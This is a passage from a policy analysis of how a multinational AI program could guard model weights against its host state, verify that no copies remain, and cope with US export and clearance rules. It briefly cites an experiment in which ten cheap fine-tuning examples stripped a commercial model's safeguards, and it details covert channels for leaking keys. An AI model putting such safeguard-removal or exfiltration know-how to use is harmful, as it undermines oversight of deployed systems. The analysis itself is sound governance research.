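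The draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves open several questions that directly affect a multinational program. They do not know whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between enclaves against the most capable states. If not, training across several countries might require shipping drives, perhaps daily, or be impossible. They are also unsure whether suitable chips will arrive in time, how low to set the limit on outgoing data, and whether developers can reliably detect malicious material in training data.

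US government work in this area is also at an early stage. In July 2026, NIST, the American standards agency, held a workshop with sessions on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a government framework for data center security (NIST 2026). The same month, NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) analyzed threats and gaps and made basic recommendations.

### When the suspect runs the site

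RAND mostly assumed that a state trying to steal model weights would be foreign and would try to stay hidden. It warned that developers would find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. Its list of attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeover, which a host state could carry out more easily than any foreign power.

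Many SL5 controls would help the host rather than constrain it, because the guards would be its citizens and the operator's own security chief would certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues already question whether self-certification by a company gives enough assurance. Eight foreign governments would surely insist on their own inspectors.

The chips raise a similar problem. SL5 requires them to reject any firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, unless the manufacturer has signed it. That keeps out hackers, but the manufacturer can still change how the chip behaves. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. If the United States were the host, it might compel one of them to sign an update that leaked keys, and the chips would accept it. There is no evidence that it has done so, but the partners would have to plan for the possibility.

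Protecting the weights from an outside thief also calls for the opposite layout from protecting them against the host. The SL5 standard puts each set of weights in one building with as few connections as possible to prevent theft, while the partners want copies and machines in several countries to guard against the host.

Research on verifying AI agreements has looked more closely at cases where the owner is distrusted. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that governments could probably verify within a few years how data centers develop and use AI, if they made a serious effort to build and install special hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists other proposals, including tamper-proof enclosures around the chips and devices that record a data center's network traffic.

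*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that monitoring a data center's outside connections would add less than 0.01 percent to its upfront cost. Monitoring the much heavier traffic inside would add roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent and would probably require random sampling. Network monitoring cannot, however, detect someone carrying out a storage drive.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has examined whether outsiders could close the hidden channels in a data center they do not own. Its paper *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* assumes that the owner will exploit any gap unless the risk of getting caught is high. A cheating owner loses if detected once, which reverses the usual problem in computer security, where a defender loses after one successful break-in.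 The paper also finds that tolerating a hidden leak of a few kilobits per second makes the defenses substantially cheaper.

Even a leak that slow would expose a shared key. At 9 kilobits per second, copying 3 terabytes of weights would take about 85 years, but copying a 256-bit key would take about 0.03 seconds. If every member kept an encrypted copy of the weights at home so that the eight could act without the host, the host would have a copy too and would need only the key to decrypt it. Detecting the theft afterwards would not retrieve the weights. The threat of detection therefore protects them only while the host values its partners' cooperation more than sole control of the model, and a host that no longer did could seize the machines instead.

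## Checking that no copies stay behind

The government that built the program would have an obvious reason to keep a copy of the model. The new authority might collapse, fall under a rival's influence or let the weights leak, and a copy on one hidden drive would protect the government in all three cases. Even if a head of government signed in good faith, an intelligence service, a contractor or a single engineer might secretly keep a copy. A government that kept nothing cannot prove it, so its partners may still suspect it and feel entitled to keep copies of their own.

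### Where the copies are

Staff copy a model constantly in the course of ordinary work, so an authority would have to account for at least these:

- Training checkpoints, the saved states from which engineers can resume a run. At 42 terabytes each in the illustrative case, one a day for 90 days would fill about 3.8 petabytes.
- Backups, often on tape or in another building.
- Serving machines. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed 3-terabyte model needs at least 38 of them, or perhaps 50 with working space. A data center with 10,000 H100s could hold 200 copies. Cutting the power wipes the chips' memory, but the servers usually keep the file on local drives as well.
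- Fine-tuned versions, which engineers have trained further for a particular job. Each is a complete working model, but its numbers differ slightly, so a search for exact matches to the original file would miss it.
- Copies on military and intelligence networks, where inspectors would be walking among the host's other secrets.
- Smaller models trained on the large model's answers, a technique called distillation. They contain none of the original weights.

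Inspectors can check a file that the host shows them, but they have almost no chance of finding a disguised one. An encrypted model looks like any other encrypted data, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that an operator could encode model weights in harmless-looking files. The treaty would also have to define what counts as a copy, especially for distilled models.

### Proving that a drive is empty

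The simplest way to deal with a declared drive is to shred it in front of witnesses. If the members want to keep the hardware, they could use a proof of secure erasure, in which a device shows that it has overwritten its memory. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, developed three versions for cheap internet-connected devices that might carry malware. The most basic one works like this:

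1. The verifier generates random data as large as the device's entire memory and divides it into numbered blocks.
2. The device stores all of it, which leaves no room for what was there before.
3. The verifier asks for one block, chosen at random, and times the reply.
4. They repeat this many times. The verifier accepts only if every block is correct and arrives within the time limit.

Random data cannot be compressed, so a device must discard some of it to keep anything else. If the device reserves a fraction q of its memory for old files, its chance of passing r rounds is roughly (1 − q)ʳ. A 100-terabyte server that secretly keeps the 6-terabyte model can answer about 94 percent of the questions, so its chance of passing is about 1 in 500 after 100 rounds and 1 in 240,000 after 200.

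The test is far less likely to detect a key. With 4-kilobyte blocks, a 32-byte key displaces only one block, and 200 questions would expose it about once in 120 million attempts. A host could therefore pass the test while keeping the key to an encrypted copy stored elsewhere.

Filling 100 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take 22 hours. Another version by Bursuc and colleagues avoids this long transfer by sending a short seed, from which the device computes the data that fills its memory.

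These tests fail if a second device can answer for the first. Bursuc and colleagues use the time limit to rule out distant devices, but that is harder in a data center. A flash drive may need a tenth of a millisecond to find a block, long enough for a signal to reach a building 10 kilometers away and return. Inspectors would have to disconnect each machine before testing it. They would also need to know each drive's true capacity, because a drive labeled 100 terabytes that holds 110 could pass with the model still on it. A host could also keep a copy on an undeclared drive in a safe and pass every test on the others.

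### Looking for an undeclared copy

Inspectors would probably start with storage records. They could list the serial number of every drive the program bought and ask to see each drive or proof of its destruction. Access logs would show how often staff had copied the weights through normal channels. But the party under inspection writes both kinds of record, and neither would include drives another agency bought from its own budget.

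Network monitors could provide better, independent evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitors that compute a short fingerprint of all the data entering or leaving a data center. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint, so the host would have to explain a 6-terabyte transfer. But the monitors would have to be in place before anyone made the copy, and a secret national program is very unlikely to have let foreigners install them.

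People may be more useful than records. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to work because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests interviewing everyone who might know of a hidden site, including the technicians who install its cooling. It also expects whistleblowers to come forward, because governments would probably sign such a treaty only if many people were alarmed about AI.

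Whistleblowers are more likely to reveal a hidden data center than a model copied to a drive. A large site needs builders, suppliers and operators, while two people could copy a model and might consider it their patriotic duty. A colleague who told a foreign inspector could go to prison under the host country's secrecy laws. Whistleblower protection would have to include immunity from those laws, and probably a home abroad, before many employees would rely on it.

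A hidden copy can be used only on suitable chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a computing site can be before monitors can no longer detect it. Satellites can reliably find a site with the equivalent of more than about 10,000 H100s. A site that size draws 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. They estimate that roughly a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could remain unaccounted for.

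A container with 100 H100s could run two compressed copies of the illustrative model, so monitoring would probably miss a copy that a small team used for cyberattacks. It would have a better chance of finding one that served an entire army or helped to train a successor.

The host could also run the old model in a declared data center, mixed in with permitted work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a classifier that distinguished training from other work by the electric current a chip draws, with 97 percent accuracy on unfamiliar types of model. That is little help here, because a forbidden copy answering questions does the same kind of work as the permitted one. A stricter check would compare the current with recordings of the declared work and flag any mismatch. Researchers have yet to establish whether those recordings are distinctive enough and stay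 valid over time.

### What inspectors could prove in South Africa

South Africa is the closest precedent for testing a government's claim that it gave everything up. It built six nuclear weapons in secret, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) arrived that November. The agency's member states wanted to know whether South Africa's list of nuclear material and sites was complete as well as correct.

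The list did not mention the weapons program. Stumpf (1995), who had chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, argued that the treaty applies only going forward and did not require South Africa to disclose the program. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the inspectors' first report did not mention weapons either.

The inspectors worked much like accountants. An enrichment plant divides uranium into a product rich in the isotope U-235, which bombs need, and a larger quantity of depleted waste. The plant cannot create or destroy U-235, so the amounts have to balance:

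U-235 in the feed = U-235 in the product + U-235 in the waste + losses

If the uranium fed into an enrichment plant exceeds the declared product and depleted uranium waste, the owner may have hidden some of the product. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an "apparent discrepancy" at both of the country's enrichment plants, probably because of poor measurement. Managers had considered the depleted uranium nearly worthless and never measured it carefully. Stumpf noted that more than 270 cylinders of it held far more U-235 than all the highly enriched uranium did. Even a small percentage error in measuring the depleted uranium could therefore be large compared with the amount of highly enriched uranium.

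The inspectors also used South Africa's plant records, which went back about 15 years although the rules required only five, and its electricity figures from 1980 onward. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US national laboratory PNNL, includes an enrichment specialist's account of reconstructing the plant's operations with hand calculators. Before he learned the declared figure, he estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. The FBI and agencies from other countries dated samples of paper and ink to check that the records were genuine. Inspectors could not date digital logs in a comparable way unless the operator had given cryptographic fingerprints of them to an outsider at the time.

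In September 1993, after 22 inspection missions, the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) judged that what the pilot plant could have produced was consistent with South Africa's declaration. The discrepancy at the other, larger plant was still unresolved. Stumpf said the investigation took 21 months, but *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023), an account by one of the inspectors, says they finished verifying South Africa's initial report by 1995 and characterized some of the waste only in 2012. The IAEA first concluded in 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

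All this happened under a government that wanted the inspectors to succeed. The enrichment specialist said that without help from the plant's own staff and scientists, "we would've had no chance".

President F. W. de Klerk ordered the weapons documents destroyed on 17 March 1993, and officials finished on 23 March, the day before he told parliament that the program had existed. Inspectors compared the surviving log books with leftover weapon parts, then took the remaining papers into the desert and burned them. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, said of possible copies, "there might be – we don't know". Kelley's first lesson is to analyze evidence thoroughly before destroying it. An AI authority should likewise catalog the host's surplus copies and logs before anyone deletes them, even if it is tempting to wipe everything on the first day.

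Model weights are more like those documents than like the uranium. Every extra kilogram of enriched uranium takes feed and electricity and leaves waste behind. Copying a file uses almost no electricity and leaves the original intact, so inspectors can't work out the number of copies from what went in or what was left over. They could do that kind of check on training, using what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data center registers its chips' work, then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Good records of this kind might reveal a large model that the host had trained and never declared, but they would not show how many times someone had copied a declared one.

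### Whether an old copy still matters

One reply is that the partners need not worry much, because newer models will soon overtake any copy the host kept. There is good evidence that any given level of ability quickly becomes common. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. At that rate, a copy that gave the host a real advantage at the transfer might give it little two years later.

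However, the argument depends on other developers continuing to make progress, and several proposals for an international authority are meant to let governments slow or pause development. The more effectively the authority restrained development, the longer the hidden copy would keep its value. During a two-year pause, for example, the copy would remain as good as the best permitted model, and its owner could use it without following the authority's rules.

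An old model also remains dangerous. One that could help a novice make a pathogen could still do so five years later, although its knowledge of software flaws would become less useful as developers fixed them. Removing its safeguards might be cheap. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a commercial model's safeguards. Hardware costs have been falling by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, the chips needed to run the copy would cost roughly a third as much after three years.

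A hidden copy would be most valuable in the first months after the transfer, but inspectors in South Africa needed 21 months even with the government's full cooperation. An authority should therefore plan as if a copy exists. For example, it could use its own model during those first months to find and repair software flaws that the copy might exploit.

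## Data centers and chips on one member's territory

A host state could run a hidden copy of the model on a few dozen chips, but training a successor takes a large data center with a high-capacity power line, a steady supply of spare parts and hundreds of staff with access to the site. The host state can interfere with all of these, however small its share of the legal ownership.

### What a host state can do

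If the program in the illustrative case had 1 million H100-class chips, they would draw about 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The host's soldiers could take over the buildings in about an hour. Seizure is the host's most valuable option because it would gain the machines as well as deny them to its partners, but it would also end any pretense of cooperation.

Cutting the power is easier to explain away, because the host could blame a grid shortage. Backup generators might keep the site running for a day or two, and no partner could deliver a gigawatt from abroad.

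The host could attract even less notice by ordering the operator to ignore the authority's instructions or copy the weights, and forbidding it from telling anyone. The companies that MacAskill's Forethought note suggests hiring, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, have to obey the courts and agencies of their home country.

The host could also stop renewing the visas of the program's 670 or so foreign nationals, which would gradually leave only its own citizens on site.

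Export licenses matter once some of the chips are abroad. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, foreign sites with 500,000 of them would need 25,000 replacements annually. A host whose companies design the chips could refuse to license their export, and the partners would struggle to find another supplier. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Allies could retaliate by withholding the Dutch machines that chip factories need, but that would reduce the supply of new chips slowly, while a power cut would stop a data center the same week.

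### Half the chips abroad

MacAskill's half-and-half rule is meant to address the concentration of data centers and chips on one member's territory. He justifies the American half partly by arguing that electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand in the US than in the other likely founding countries.

The draft treaty in his Forethought note has a badly worded version of the rule, which puts half of the chips on US territory and half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". Because the US is itself a founding member, the clause read literally would allow every chip to be in the US. It would also allow one ally to host the whole foreign half, which would give that ally the same power over its half as the US had over the other.

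To meet the rule as MacAskill intended it, the program in the illustrative case could ship 500,000 chips abroad. If these were divided evenly, each of the eight partners would have 62,500, or 6.25 percent of the total. A host that seized its own sites would then have half of the chips instead of all of them, and a training run that had taken 90 days would take at least 180. The partners could continue with the other half if they had stored the encrypted weights at home and six of them contributed their shares of the key. Training would probably be harder for them than for the host, because they would have to link sites in several countries securely.

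Power cuts and visa refusals would also do less damage, since the foreign sites would keep running and displaced staff could move to them. An order to an American operator might still affect those sites. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers must give data they control to investigators with a warrant, wherever the data is stored. The foreign sites would therefore be safer with local operators.

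Finding that much capacity outside the United States would be difficult. Gomes cites 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI that put the US share of the world's AI cluster performance at about three-quarters and China's at about 15 percent. Epoch's list covered only a minority of the world's clusters, so the split is approximate. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, also put the two countries' combined share of frontier computing power at about 90 percent. If an international project used a tenth of the world's capacity, the half outside the US would equal about half of all capacity outside the US and China. Most of the chips for that half would have to come from the host or from new production, and US export rules cover both.

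### What a kill switch can do

A kill switch lets the partners turn the machines off if the host seizes them. The simplest kind works by remote command, but the host could block the command by cutting the cables before sending in soldiers. A better design would require the chips to receive fresh approval every few days to keep running, so cutting the cables would shut them down too.

The partners would also have to decide how many leaders must agree to shut the program down. If any one of nine leaders could do so alone, and each had a 1 percent chance per year of doing it by mistake or in a quarrel, the chance of a needless shutdown would be 8.6 percent per year.

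If all the chips are in the host state, the host seizes them, and the other eight disable them, no one can use them. The eight would still have the encrypted weights and enough shares of the key, but nothing to run the model on. To keep using it, they would need their own chips, electricity and engineers who knew the system, which the half share abroad would provide.

The host would probably recover from a shutdown first. If it were the US, it would have most of the world's other chips and could replace the disabled ones. It might also have a hidden copy of the model running on 50 chips that no kill switch controlled. The threat of a shutdown is therefore strongest when the host badly needs those particular machines, for example in the middle of a long training run. The threat weakens as the partners come to depend on the model, because a government whose hospitals and banks used it would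 be shutting down its own services. MacAskill's draft treaty has no clause on kill switches, and the partners would want one that settled these details.

### Headquarters agreements

International bodies usually protect themselves from their hosts through a treaty called a headquarters agreement. The IAEA has had one with Austria since 1957. Austrian officials may enter its headquarters in Vienna only with the director general's consent. If the electricity supply fails, Austria must treat the agency's needs as equal to those of its own essential government offices. It must also help people on agency business enter the country and give them visas promptly.

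A separate 1959 agreement among the IAEA's member states protects the agency's property from search, requisition and expropriation, "wherever located and by whomsoever held". The agency is also immune from lawsuits unless it waives that immunity. Another clause exempts goods it ships for official use from import and export restrictions. If an AI authority's agreement included the same clause, the authority could argue that its chips needed no export license, so an American negotiator would probably fight hard to remove the clause.

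The legal protections a host country gives an international organization have limits. The 1955 agreement between Switzerland and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets the Swiss government take precautions for the country's security, though the government must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow. A host that considered advanced AI a security matter could apply such a clause to almost anything.

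ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France, must follow French law on nuclear safety and licensing. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator withheld permission for the next stage of assembly because of safety concerns. A host can therefore halt an international project through ordinary regulation while leaving its legal immunities intact. Rules on fire safety, cybersecurity or the power grid could halt a data center in the same way.

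Using contractors leaves another gap, because the IAEA's wording would protect the authority's machines even in a company's building but would not exempt the company from the host's laws. The remedy is also slow, since disputes between the IAEA and Austria go to three arbitrators, who would need months to rule on a seizure that the host could complete in an hour.

CERN's geography gives it an extra safeguard. Its largest accelerator runs under both France and Switzerland, so either country could stop it, but neither could take the whole machine. However, CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so neither host has had much reason to seize anything. Their decades of good behavior are therefore weak evidence of how a government would treat the world's leading AI system.

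### What American law allows

The United States has hosted the United Nations since the 1940s under an agreement that obliges it to admit people on UN business. But in 1988 it refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, so the General Assembly moved to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 it refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and his delegation, so Abbas spoke by video. If the country hosting a data center refused entry to international staff, the data center could not be moved abroad as the 1988 meeting was.

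Most international organizations in the US get their immunities from the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. The president grants these immunities by executive order and may revoke them at any time. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the act gives organizations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which does not cover many commercial activities. An authority that sold access to its model could easily be sued. A treaty could provide broader immunity, but Congress could override it in American courts by passing a clear later law.

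The government can also direct industry. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress must periodically renew, lets the president put defense orders ahead of other customers' and allocate materials, services and facilities. A president could use it to send next year's chips to an American agency instead of the authority. The act's original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, but a section of the Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. That section was written for factories, and it is unclear whether a data center's work would count.

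Other laws would let a president freeze foreign-owned property in a declared emergency, or take control of communications lines during a war or the threat of one.

A president who acted without authority from Congress might lose in court. During the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. The owners got their mills back in working order, but two months would be ample time to copy a model's weights, and returning the data center would not undo that. The partners would do better to have Congress exempt the authority's sites from each of these powers by name, although a later Congress could repeal the exemption.

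### Export rules on chips

The US began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader regulation, the AI diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three tiers, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. Eighteen allies could buy chips with almost no restriction. Most other countries had caps, which they could raise by reaching an understanding with Washington, and states under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy none. Companies from top-tier countries that built beyond the caps had to keep 75 percent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries.

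The diffusion rule was also the first to put model weights under export control. As Woodward and Rogoyski explain, it covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted weights that anyone could download. Nobody could send the controlled weights to bottom-tier countries. According to Jenner & Block, only companies headquartered in top-tier countries could store them elsewhere abroad, and only in data centers that met strict security standards. All eight other founders in MacAskill's design were top-tier countries. But the rule depended on where a company had its headquarters and did not clearly provide for an authority owned by nine governments, which would probably have needed special permission.

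Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule's changes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The Trump administration announced that month that it would scrap the rule, and no government enforced it.

Policy toward China then loosened for a time. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. Exporters must certify, among other things, that the US has enough of these chips and that production for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. In a shortage, an international authority could expect similar conditions that put American customers first.

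The current rules, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. They formally repeal the diffusion rule and add license requirements for five countries where officials see a high risk of smuggling. The secretary of commerce can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the repeal also abolished the export category for model weights.

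### Licenses for moving the hardware

Under these rules, a US host that moved part of the program abroad would need licenses for some destinations and not others:

| Move | License in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips to MacAskill's eight other founders | None based on destination |
| Chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Required, except for US-headquartered companies whose suppliers report the shipment |
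| Chips to countries on US lists for security, missile or arms-embargo concerns, including China | Required |
| Chips to a data center anywhere that will give Chinese-headquartered customers significant computing power | Required |
| Model weights | No standing category, but Commerce can require a license by letter |

The exception in the second row could stop applying after a transfer. An American company could receive chips at its data center in Singapore without a license, but if the authority took over the site, the next delivery would probably need a license.

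Chinese membership, which MacAskill would encourage, would cause more trouble because the authority could need an American license to serve a Chinese member from a data center in Britain or Japan. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for significant computing power at 12 million points on a US scale of chip performance. That is about 760 H100s, or less than 0.1 percent of the chips in the illustrative case.

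American export rules also cover re-exports, so a partner that wanted to move machines from Germany to Singapore would need a US license. Morrison Foerster points out that the rules still cover many chips made abroad with American technology, wherever those chips are going. Buying directly from a factory in Taiwan would therefore not free the partners from the host's export controls. The eight founders need no license today, but the secretary of commerce could change that without asking Congress.

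Sharing the model by remote access has traditionally been simpler. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that Commerce had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not subject to export rules. Commerce took a similar view of foreigners using software on an American server if they could not download it. The November rule narrows that position mainly for Chinese customers, but the June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's models showed that Commerce can also restrict access by letter.

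Congress may soon make the rules stricter. In July, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move to put three export control measures into the annual defense bill. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, endorsed them on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The bill was still pending on 4 December, when Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described the three:

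- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chip sales.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls.

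The Chip Security Act matters most for a half share abroad, because it would let the host monitor where its partners' machines are. Faisal also reported that, even without a law, Nvidia will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the US to use software that can track its chips for American government audits. If Congress puts restrictions into statute, a president will no longer be able to waive them for an international authority by changing a regulation.

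A host's power to deny access can push partners away even if the host never uses it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The US kept the ability to deny its GPS service in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Partners who doubted their supply of chips might likewise build a parallel AI program, which would defeat much of the purpose of a joint one.

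Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement could make the supply more dependable by letting countries import advanced chips if an international agency had certified their regulation of AI. The host could still break the agreement, so partners would be wise to keep spares as well. At a failure rate of 5 percent a year, a three-year reserve for 500,000 chips would be about 75,000, enough to keep the foreign half running while the governments negotiated or found another supplier.

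## Clearing foreign nationals for secret work

Even a data center with plenty of spare chips needs engineers who are allowed to see the system they run. Three imaginary employees of the program in the illustrative case show how American rules would apply to foreign nationals: a British engineer who maintains the servers holding the weights, a Dutch researcher who trains new models, and a Chinese researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities. In this example, the US is the host and its partners are the eight other founders in MacAskill's design, which include Britain and the Netherlands but not China.

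### Citizens only, with one exception

Only US citizens are eligible for an American security clearance under Executive Order 12968, as ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* explains, so even a permanent resident of 20 years does not qualify. The exception is a Limited Access Authorization, which lets one foreigner see specified classified information. The contractor rules in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) require that the person have rare skills that a particular contract urgently needs, and that no suitable citizen be readily available.

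The authorization goes no higher than Secret. It also excludes:

- Restricted Data
- intelligence information
- communications security information, such as the details of codes and keys
- anything that an American official has not found releasable to the person's own country
- classified information that a third government supplied
- NATO information, unless the person's own government provides a NATO clearance certificate and the work is for a specific NATO contract

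This would leave the British engineer with little to do. The US would probably classify a leading secret model as Top Secret, and the keys protecting the weights might count as communications security. If the Dutch government contributed a classified file, the engineer could not read it, because it came from a third government. The Chinese researcher would get nothing, since it is hard to imagine an official declaring the program's findings releasable to China.

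Foreigners also have to wait longer because, unlike US citizens, they cannot start work on temporary eligibility, which normally lasts up to a year, while investigators finish their checks. Contractors may not request clearances just to build up a reserve of cleared staff, so the program would struggle to prepare its partners' engineers before the treaty took effect.

Most of these limits come from presidential orders and agency regulations, which a president could change without Congress. Restricted Data is the main exception, because Congress created that category by statute.

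### How allies vouch for each other's people

The US shares secrets with foreigners all the time, but usually by dealing with their governments. If London sent the British engineer to the program as its representative, the process would go roughly like this:

1. British officials vet the engineer and certify the clearance to Washington.
2. American officials confirm that the two countries have a general security agreement, in which each promises to protect the other's classified material. The agreement does not oblige either of them to share anything.
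3. A disclosure official applies the National Disclosure Policy, which governs what classified military information each foreign government may receive. The agency that produced the information must consent.
4. Another office decides whether the release needs an export license. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the contractor rules, permission to disclose information does not amount to permission to export it.
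5. Any documents or equipment travel through channels that both governments have approved, as the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency explains in DCSA's *International Transfers*.

A British clearance never converts into an American one. An older rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allowed the US to use an ally's written assurance when granting a Limited Access Authorization, but only if the person met all the other investigative requirements.

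American military bases abroad already give some local employees access to secrets. The *Traditional Security Checklist* (2026), STIG Viewer's copy of a Defense Department document, lets these employees use classified systems only if they have passed vetting and both the disclosure policy and the treaty governing the base permit it. They get only the access their job requires. An international authority could probably adapt this arrangement for technicians with narrow duties. It would suit researchers less well, because they often cannot predict which files they will need.

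NATO's practice is simpler and probably a better model. Each member vets its own citizens to a common standard and certifies them to the others. But a NATO certificate covers only information that belongs to NATO, so it would not give access to any member's national files. Four of MacAskill's nine founding countries (Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea) are also outside NATO. If the authority adopted the same practice, every member would rely on the weakest of the nine vetting services. Even a capable service can fail, as Britain's did when it cleared Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

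### Export rules on what staff learn

Even unclassified work can require a license. The deemed export rule, described in BIS's *Export* (2025), covers controlled technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Model weights do not clearly fit any of these categories and no longer have their own. The rule therefore matters most for source code, technical know-how and any controlled information in a model's answers. Commerce can impose broader restrictions, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

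The State Department runs a separate and stricter system for weapons and related technical data, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department considers only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR count every citizenship the person has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. If a British engineer had given up Chinese citizenship 20 years ago, Commerce would treat sharing controlled technical data with the engineer as an export to Britain, and the State Department would treat it as an export to China as well.

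The deemed export rule does not apply to a Chinese researcher with a green card, as BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm. She could work with any export-controlled source code but still could not open classified files.

Employers handle these rules with a technology control plan, a set of written procedures for who may reach controlled technology and under what conditions. Commerce expects the plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. In Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel argue that every leading AI company whose foreign staff might reach controlled information should have one. They would also have companies record what staff ask a model and what it answers, because the usual access logs only show who opened which file, and a model can produce controlled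 information that was never in any file.

Section 126.18 of the ITAR could be especially useful to an international authority. It lets foreign companies, foreign governments and international organizations with American permission to receive unclassified defense items share those items with employees of other nationalities. The employer can rely on clearances from the host government. Otherwise it must have staff sign confidentiality agreements and must screen them for "substantive contacts" with embargoed countries. Under eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, these contacts include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their nationals, business ties, a home, a salary and continued allegiance.

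Nationality alone does not disqualify anyone, but contacts with certain countries, including China, create a presumption of risk. Read literally, this rule would count a Chinese researcher's phone calls to her parents. The State Department's 2011 guidance more sensibly focused on relationships that might lead someone to pass on the data.

The Dutch researcher would have the least trouble, because another part of the section exempts employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. They must normally sign a confidentiality agreement, and they must be in one of those countries or the US when they receive the data. South Korea is the only one of MacAskill's founding countries missing from the list, so the program's Korean staff would need to get a clearance or pass the contacts test.

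A clause on classified items might also cover the British engineer, but it applies only to British and Australian citizens who have a second nationality, hold a sufficient clearance and work for approved British or Australian organizations. An authority owned by nine governments might not qualify as such an organization.

A transfer could make this part of the rules easier to meet. Section 126.18 does not cover an American company's foreign staff in the United States, but it might cover the same people once they worked for an international organization. The authority would still need American permission to receive the data.

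None of this would help the Chinese researcher much. The ITAR set a policy of denying licenses for China, according to FindLaw's copy of the rules, so the State Department would almost certainly reject an application for her. The Commerce Department might grant her a license for less sensitive technology. Each application covers one person and includes a resume, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will be passed on. She would have to stay away from the controlled work while she waited. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that companies exclude such employees from tests designed to draw weapons-related answers out of a model, but let them use the model for other things. That is a reasonable compromise for most researchers, but this researcher's job is to run those tests.

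### How many people this affects
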